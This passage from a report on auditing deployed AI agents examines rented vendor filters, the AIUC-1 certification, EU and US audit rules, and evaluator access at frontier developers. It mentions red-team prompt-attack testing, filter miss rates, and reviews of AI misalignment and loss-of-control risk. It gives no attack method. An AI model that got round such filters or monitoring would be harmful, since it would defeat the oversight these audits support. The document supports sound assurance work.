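Several requirements apply directly to controls that a vendor runs. The last two columns distinguish what a company should do from what it may do:

| Requirement | Should | May |
|---|---|---|
| B005, input filtering | Filter inputs before they reach the model, for example with another company's moderation service | Record why it chose the filter and thresholds, and periodically measure false positives and false negatives |
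| E004, approval of changes | Name someone to approve changes of model, added or removed guardrails, and other material changes | Digitally sign software components |
| E006, checks on vendors | Assess upstream model providers' data handling, security and compliance | None listed |
| E015, logs | Record inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store the logs securely | Record approvals and whole chains of actions, and make logs tamper-evident so that gaps show |
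| E017, transparency (optional) | Document its major AI systems | Document which security duties belong to the platform and which to the deployer |

The most important entry is the "may" for input filtering, because a company can meet this requirement without measuring how often its rented filter is wrong. The quarterly tests by outsiders partly make up for this, since they may show that harmful or out-of-scope replies get through. But they test the agent as a whole, so they could miss a weak filter if the model is cautious.

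The requirement on changes has a different gap. AIUC gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a material change. In the invented case, the filter's catch rate fell from 90% to 82%, a drop of about 9%, so the update would not count. But the number of misses in 400 texts rose from 40 to 72, an increase of 80%, so the company should state which figure it uses. The requirement also concerns changes that the company itself approves, and nobody at the retailer approved the vendor's update.

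AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than the core of its own standard. AIUC recommends reassessing the affected controls whenever a model, a guardrail or a critical supplier changes. It also suggests keeping evidence of the provider's duty to announce changes, and recommends logging every tool call, the decision at each checkpoint and every human approval. An auditor of a rented filter would want all of these, and AIUC could change more of them from "may" to "should".

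AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Early in 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. Two certificates from the same year may therefore be based on different versions, so buyers should ask which version the auditor used.

### Who tests and who certifies

AIUC divides the work with outside audit firms. Schellman, which became the first of these in February 2026, describes the process in an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance. With the certificate at the end, the steps are:

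1. The company and AIUC settle which agent and which requirements are in scope.
2. AIUC's team helps the company fix gaps in its policies, practices and technology.
3. AIUC tests the agent in production with realistic attacks and other difficult cases.
4. The audit firm examines the company's evidence against the standard.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months and requires tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that holds one.

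Audit firms describe their part in certification differently. Sensiba (2026) mentions a review of the company's production code, settings and logs. The British certifier BSI offers an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The two firms may do the same work in practice, but a shop relying on the certificate should ask whether the auditor checked the live system's settings or only a policy about them.

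Quarterly testing is AIUC-1's main advantage for rented controls. Suppose AIUC tests the retailer's agent in early February and again in early May. The vendor's update on 14 April could affect the May results even if nobody announced it. The retailer might then learn of the problem about three weeks after the update, whereas a yearly audit could take many months to reveal it. However, AIUC would need to ask enough comparable medical questions in both tests to tell whether worse results came from a weaker filter or from chance.

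### What certificate holders publish

On 27 August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform that the accounting firm developed itself. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests in areas including false statements, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt attacks.

The announcement gives the product's name, the number of tests and their general subjects, but not the number of failures, their severity, the dates of the tests or the versions of the model and filters. AIUC itself recommends that an assurance record identify the tested configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and any open findings. KPMG did not publish most of this, though it may show customers a fuller report in private.

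The 900 figure is hard to interpret without those details. If a quarter of the tests concerned high-risk subjects and the platform passed them all, its failure rate on those subjects could be as high as 1.3%. If some tests were rewordings of others, that rate could be higher. The total also omits whether the platform failed any tests and passed them only after being repaired, which would be useful to know.

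AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports an even larger number, more than 5,000 simulated attacks on ElevenLabs's voice-agent platform. AIUC says the tests "proved the robustness" of the product but doesn't publish a failure rate. According to the announcement, businesses run more than three million agents on the platform. Each business can give its agents different instructions and connect them to different tools, so a certificate for the platform can't show that every agent is set up safely.

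In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC writes that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Even if the retailer's vendor had an AIUC-1 certificate, the retailer would still have to test its own agent with its own settings.

Some companies claim more than their certificates support. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that certification validates its agents "operate safely" in customers' work. AIUC told the Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

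### Criticisms of AIUC-1

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sets out the main objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides what counts as one and which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The retailer could submit a version of its agent that looks up orders but can't issue refunds. A shop owner who saw "AIUC-1 certified" on the website would probably assume the certificate covered refunds.

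AIUC could fix much of this by applying its own definition of an "agentic system" to its certificates. The definition, which it proposed to the Financial Stability Board, includes an agent's tools, permissions, human oversight and operating environment. If every public certificate listed these, readers could see that the refund tool was missing.

Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society groups. This seems overstated for the safety group, since the July 2026 release requires outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs every three months. The warning fits the society group better, because the core evidence of safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons is the model developer's own test results, so the standard relies on vendors' claims about their own controls.

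The most serious objection is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose fees came from the companies they rated. According to Schellman's account of the process, AIUC also helps applicants fix their gaps before it tests them. This creates another conflict, because AIUC is partly testing the results of its own advice.

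AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a certifier that pays when an agent fails has more reason to look for failures than one that only collects a fee. AIUC also says its tests supply the risk profile insurers need, so insurers may see detailed test results that customers don't.

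Its force depends on who bears the losses. AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs says that "leading insurers" offer the cover. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, says AIUC earns commission on an insurer's policies, some of it contingent. Contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are. If that is the whole arrangement, heavy losses would reduce AIUC's income, but the insurer would pay the claims.

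Insurance also covers only some of what the retailer promised. If the agent pays a $240 refund without approval or tells Maria where João lives, the retailer has broken its policy, but probably nobody will file an insurance claim. A wrong dose could lead to a large claim, perhaps years later. Insured losses are therefore better evidence of whether AIUC prevents expensive accidents than of whether certified agents follow their rules.

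Finally, AIUC itself accredits the audit firms, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers get their accreditation from bodies such as ANAB, which don't write the standard or issue the certificates. Sensiba received full accreditation in November 2026 after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Watching a firm at work is a sensible test of its competence, but an AIUC-1 auditor that thought AIUC's tests were poor would have to criticise the organisation that decides whether it keeps its accreditation.

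AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". An outside accreditor would solve part of this problem. AIUC could also let other qualified firms run the technical tests and publish the failure rates of certified agents.

### The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC presented a joint assurance certification that they are piloting. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

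The combination makes sense because a Type 2 SOC 2 report covers the retailer's controls throughout a period, while AIUC-1 adds repeated tests of what the agent does. The shops would benefit most if the auditor's report included the test results, with the number of failures and the settings in use. KPMG's announcement leaves out this information.

Combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 would not necessarily expose the vendor's filter to outside review. The retailer could still exclude the vendor's controls from the SOC 2 part, and the July release of AIUC-1 doesn't require the vendor to identify its classifier. The concern about AIUC's roles would also remain unless someone else took over the testing or the certification. Before relying on such a report, a shop should ask who ran the tests and who decided the agent had passed.

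### The three schemes and the four claims

| Claim | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: every clause of the policy has a control | The company links its risks to controls, but need not do so for each clause of the agent's policy | Helps identify which company is responsible for each control | Lists safeguards for common risks; the company can add its own rules through its risk taxonomy |
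| Configuration: the deployer set each control as it says | The certifier samples records to see whether staff follow the company's own procedures | Divides the checks between the vendor, the retailer and their customers | The auditor examines settings, and someone must approve added or removed guardrails |
| Execution: the control ran on every action | Requires event logs while the system is in use | Helps the auditor decide which company to ask for records | Requires logs of activity and tool calls; tamper-evident logs that reveal gaps are optional |
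| Effectiveness: the control stops violations often enough | The company sets its own targets and reviews its results | Advises application providers to arrange assessments at least yearly and after significant changes | Requires outside tests at least every three months, but the requirements set no maximum failure rate |

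## Access to the vendor and the auditor's independence

The retailer's auditor would like one document from the vendor, a list of the dates when the vendor changed the classifier behind the medical filter. But the vendor is not a party to the auditor's contract with the retailer. The retailer can give the auditor access to its own systems and pass on any rights in its cloud contract. Standard cloud contracts rarely include a right to inspect, and usually provide the vendor's SOC 2 report and certificates instead.

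A vendor has good reason to limit inspections by its customers' auditors. It would have to receive many of them, and because customers share the same computers, an inspector working for one customer could see another's data.

### Rights that a contract can supply

Customers can ask for more than the standard terms. For a rented filter, these clauses would help an auditor most:

- The vendor answers the auditor's written questions within ten working days, and a named manager signs the answers.
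- The auditor may test the live service and publish the results. Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results.
- After a serious failure, an auditor whom both sides accept may inspect the relevant records at the vendor.
- If the vendor rents the classifier from another company, that company accepts the same duties.

A shop that spends $30,000 a year with the vendor will probably get none of these, while a large bank might get most of them. If the retailer can get only one, it should ask for the signed answers. They take the vendor an hour or two, and a false answer could put it in breach of contract. The auditor still has to take the vendor's word, but a manager who has to sign a statement like "we changed this classifier once between January and June" will probably check it first.

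### What banks can demand under DORA

EU law adds to the bargaining power that banks have with their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025, specifies what their contracts with these suppliers must contain. Its purpose is to keep financial companies running when their technology fails or comes under attack.

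Suppose a bank rents the same filters as the retailer for an agent that handles disputed card payments. Under DORA, the bank would go through these steps:

1. The bank decides whether the agent supports a critical or important function, broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that handles payment disputes may well qualify, but one that tells people when branches open does not.
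2. If the agent qualifies, the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.
3. The contract must also set precise performance targets, and the vendor must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet them.
4. The bank decides in advance how often to audit and what to examine, depending on the risk. For complex technology, it must check that the auditors have the necessary skills.
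5. If an inspection would affect the rights of the vendor's other customers, the two sides may agree on another form of assurance.

DORA doesn't mention miss rates, but the bank could include a maximum miss rate among its performance targets. If the limit were 15%, an update that raised the rate from 10% to 18% would breach it, and the bank could argue that the vendor had to report the update. Without such a target, an auditor with unrestricted access might find an orderly release process but have no figure to judge the filter against.

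A companion EU regulation allows banks to use certificates and audit reports supplied by the vendor, but not to rely on them alone over time. The bank must check that they cover the controls it depends on and that the auditor tested whether those controls operated effectively. It must also keep the right to request a wider scope and to carry out its own audits. A bank that followed these rules would have noticed the gap between the retailer's two clean SOC 2 reports.

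European supervisors can also inspect the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. But they supervise these companies to protect financial stability, so they are unlikely to spend much time on how one filter handles Portuguese.

DORA shows that large cloud companies can accept audit rights and stay in business. The retailer could use DORA's audit clauses as a template, but it can't force the vendor to accept them because the regulation doesn't cover retailers.

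### Sharing the cost of an audit

A legal right to inspect is of little use to a company that can't afford an inspection. DORA's rules therefore let financial companies pool their audits, so that one team examines a supplier for all of them. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European financial companies, audits cloud providers this way.

Retailers could share the cost of one inspection if the vendor agreed. If an inspection costs $200,000, one retailer will do without it, but 40 retailers would pay $5,000 each. The vendor would host one inspection team instead of 40, and would find it harder to refuse 40 customers than one.

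A pooled audit suits what its members share. The auditors could examine the history of classifier builds, the approval of updates, and the filter for prompt attacks, which works much the same way for all the vendor's customers. They could not give each retailer a miss rate for medical advice, because each retailer defines the topic itself and serves different customers. Each member would still have to test its own settings.

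The members must also agree on a scope and a date, and a classifier update a week later could make some of the results obsolete. If the team misses a weakness, all 40 retailers miss it. A member may also learn something alarming about the vendor that the confidentiality agreement prevents it from telling the shops that use the member's own website.

Users paid jointly for inspections long before cloud computing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the inspection organisation TÜV.

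### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies beyond finance, but its strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in some regulated products. The retailer's customer-service agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so the duties below would not help its auditor.

Suppose, though, that the retailer builds a second agent on the same platform to screen job applicants. The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name. For the hiring agent, that would be the retailer, although it rents the model and the filters. It would then have these duties:

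- Logging. The system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Technical documentation. The provider records software versions, tools from other companies, measures of accuracy, and dated and signed test reports, and keeps the file for ten years.
- Supplier cooperation. The provider and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

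The cooperation duty is the most useful one for rented controls. The retailer can't document a filter's versions and accuracy if the vendor won't disclose them, so the duty would give the retailer a legal argument for demanding them. But the Act also protects trade secrets, and the two sides would probably argue about which information is "necessary". The duty doesn't give the retailer's auditor a right to enter the vendor's offices.

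The six-month minimum is shorter than many audits need, so the retailer could lawfully delete January's logs before an auditor arrives in August.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A retailer signing a three-year cloud contract now should still ask for the cooperation clause, because the contract will run past the first of these dates.

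Even then, an outside auditor may never see the hiring agent. For hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider does its own assessment. Providers of biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body if they haven't fully applied the official standards, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment for that product. A regulator can ask for the hiring agent's documentation, but the retailer could start using the agent without any independent test of its controls.

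### American audit laws and the White House accord

American lawmakers have concentrated on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on some of the bills, describes the measures that three states enacted in 2026.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Even if the retailer's vendor were a frontier developer, a filter that misses advice about cough syrup would fall well outside the scope of that audit.

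California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids unregistered people and companies to offer or conduct AI audits. An accounting firm that tests the retailer's filter might have to register, depending on how broadly the law's definition of an AI audit applies. Registration would allow the firm to conduct audits but would not give it access to the vendor.

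Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing for such organisations and recommend a law.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). It also calls for internal controls and an independent board committee to oversee the findings, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply many of the filters that deployers rent, were not among the six signatories.

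| Rule | Who has to comply | Does it reach the rented filter of a deployed agent? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial companies, through their contracts with suppliers | Yes, if the agent supports a critical or important function |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and their suppliers | For listed uses such as hiring, from December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | No. It concerns catastrophic risks |
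| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency and companies that offer AI audits | Only by regulating who may do the audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | No |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | It may cover their own safeguards, but gives customers' auditors no access |

A European bank therefore has the best legal position, and an American shop has almost none.

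### What developers have shown to evaluators

Frontier developers have agreed to let some outsiders see far more than a cloud customer can. The terms of those agreements show what a vendor might accept without a law requiring it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of these companies examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. A few members of the audit team would read the most sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor who tests the retailer's filter and accepts the vendor's signed statement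 about updates would provide assurance near the bottom of this scale.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced models, has the most experience with such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The terms were much narrower for a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it could have blocked an unfavourable review.

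On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A day later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge those redactions.

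Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic named four conditions for evaluating advanced models: expertise, independence, freedom to publish, and enough access, including to information about how the safeguards work. It also reports that only METR had reached the top of the company's three tiers for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

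METR's next report showed how much redaction rights matter. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table what is missing, but they can't check the conclusions.

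OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

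### What carries over to production controls

None of these agreements lets anyone examine a shop's medical filter. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and METR's November report covered the pace of research. Evidence that a developer supervises its own models well reveals little about the settings a customer chose.

Some of the terms would still improve an audit of the retailer. Apollo's rule on staff statements would work almost unchanged. The auditor would ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it changed the classifier once, and would report any refusal. The shops would learn more from "the vendor declined to confirm this" than from a report that omits the subject.

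Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. For the retailer, the February miss rate would expire with the vendor's next announced update.

A ban on customer data, like Anthropic's, would not be a major obstacle to testing a filter, because the retailer could supply its own transcripts with names removed. Running the test in a secure enclave, as in *Attestable Audits*, would prevent the vendor from seeing the correct answers and the retailer from seeing the classifier.

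Redaction should also matter less in audits of safety controls. Evidence about how fast a developer's research is moving may help its competitors, but they can't copy a filter by learning that it missed 72 of 400 texts. Protecting trade secrets would therefore not justify removing that figure.

The claims here are also easier to test than claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Companies rarely make structured claims about loss-of-control risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. An outsider could prove or disprove the claim that "the filter misses at most 15% of replies like these", and pharmacists can help test it in a week.

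### Procedures and results

An auditor with access to the vendor could use it to check procedures, such as whether a second engineer approved the April update and whether the internal tests passed, as the vendor's own rules require. The auditor could also use it to judge results by asking whether the filter stops enough medical advice. A vendor whose internal tests contained no questions about medicines could pass the first check and fail the second.

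Accountants offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out steps chosen in advance and report what they find, without giving an overall opinion. A vendor could hire a firm to confirm each month which classifier build ran in each region. This would cost little and reveal few secrets, and every customer's auditor could use the result to decide when to test again. It would not, however, be evidence that the filter works.

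The laws also differ on what auditors must check. The Transparency Coalition expects auditors to verify that developers follow the law and their safety protocols, which is mostly a procedural check. According to Desai, the White House accord calls for outsiders to assess whether the controls work, which is harder. A company could meet the wording of either requirement with a very easy test.

An auditor who judges results has much more discretion, and so more ways to please a client, than one who checks an approval record for a signature. Suppose the filter misses 5% of blunt advice, such as "take two more tablets", and 30% of advice that is only implied. If 80% of an auditor's test texts give blunt advice and the rest only imply it, the miss rate is 10%. If half of them are blunt, it is 17.5%. With a limit of 15%, the same filter passes the first test and fails the second, even if both auditors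 report their results honestly. Independence therefore matters more when the auditor chooses and marks the tests.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A vendor that wants a clean report has a reason to hire an auditor whose tests are blunt. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, fears that AI developers will choose lenient auditors in the same way. He draws a comparison with credit rating agencies, as Korman did for AIUC. If one agency refused to give a bank's package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. A strict agency would have lost business immediately.

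Scholl argues against a proposal from Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. Under it, the government would set standards for outcomes and license private verifiers, which could lose their licences if they failed to enforce the standards. Developers that chose to take part would get partial protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made a similar proposal in 2023.

Supporters of licensing private verifiers argue that governments often lack the technical staff to test AI systems and are slow to change their rules. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly for this reason. Competing verifiers might also find better ways to measure safety, and the government could punish a verifier by revoking its licence. Scholl replies that verifiers would compete on speed and price while meeting only the minimum standard. Assigning verifiers to companies at random would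 stop companies from choosing a lenient one, but he thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve them.

Scholl is right about the incentive, but his comparison with rating agencies fits filters less well than packaged mortgages. Investors could wait years to find out that a rating was wrong. If an auditor reports that a filter has a 10% miss rate, a sceptical customer can test it with its own texts the next day. A lenient auditor would therefore risk embarrassment, provided the report identifies the settings, the dates and the kinds of text. If the report omits these details, the comparison is much stronger.

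Liability protection could also work against deployers. If its certificate shielded the vendor from a claim over a failed filter, the retailer might have to bear more of the loss.

Letting the customer choose the auditor solves only part of the problem. Under DORA, a bank can send its own auditor, who has no reason to favor the vendor. But the retailer also wants to show its auditor's report to the shops, so it too wants a clean result. Scholl notes that some buyers may prefer an undemanding verifier, and the retailer might be one of them. The shops or their insurers would have more reason to want a strict test, but they would have to pay for it.

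Auditors can depend on a vendor for more than money. Koivula and Tlaie list equity in the assessed company, heavy reliance on one client, and the hope of a job there later. METR depends less on fees because it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it needs for much of its work. Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Mother Jones considers the arrangement far less independent than bank supervision is expected to be, and Anthropic still decides whom to let in.

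Employees also have to feel safe talking to an auditor. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows about an unannounced update may now hesitate to mention it to an outsider. The private interviews METR proposes would help.

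Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest before work starts, and independent reviews of the quality of that work. She criticises the White House accord for leaving all of this undefined. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so strict qualification rules could keep out cheaper competitors. She may still be right, and her example of an evaluator testing controls it helped design is a real danger. The same concern applies to AIUC, which helps companies prepare for its own tests.

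Qualification rules also need to cover the right skills. Desai accepts that technical testers and assurance professionals each know things the others don't. An accountant may not notice that 300 test texts are rewordings of 30 questions, and a red-teamer may not ask whether the log of blocked replies is complete.

Beyond disclosure, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which carry out assessments themselves.

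An independent auditor can still do a useless audit if the scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For the retailer, a narrow scope might mean testing the medical filter only in English. The retailer should therefore let the shops comment on the scope before it chooses an auditor, because the shops' customers might take the wrong dose.
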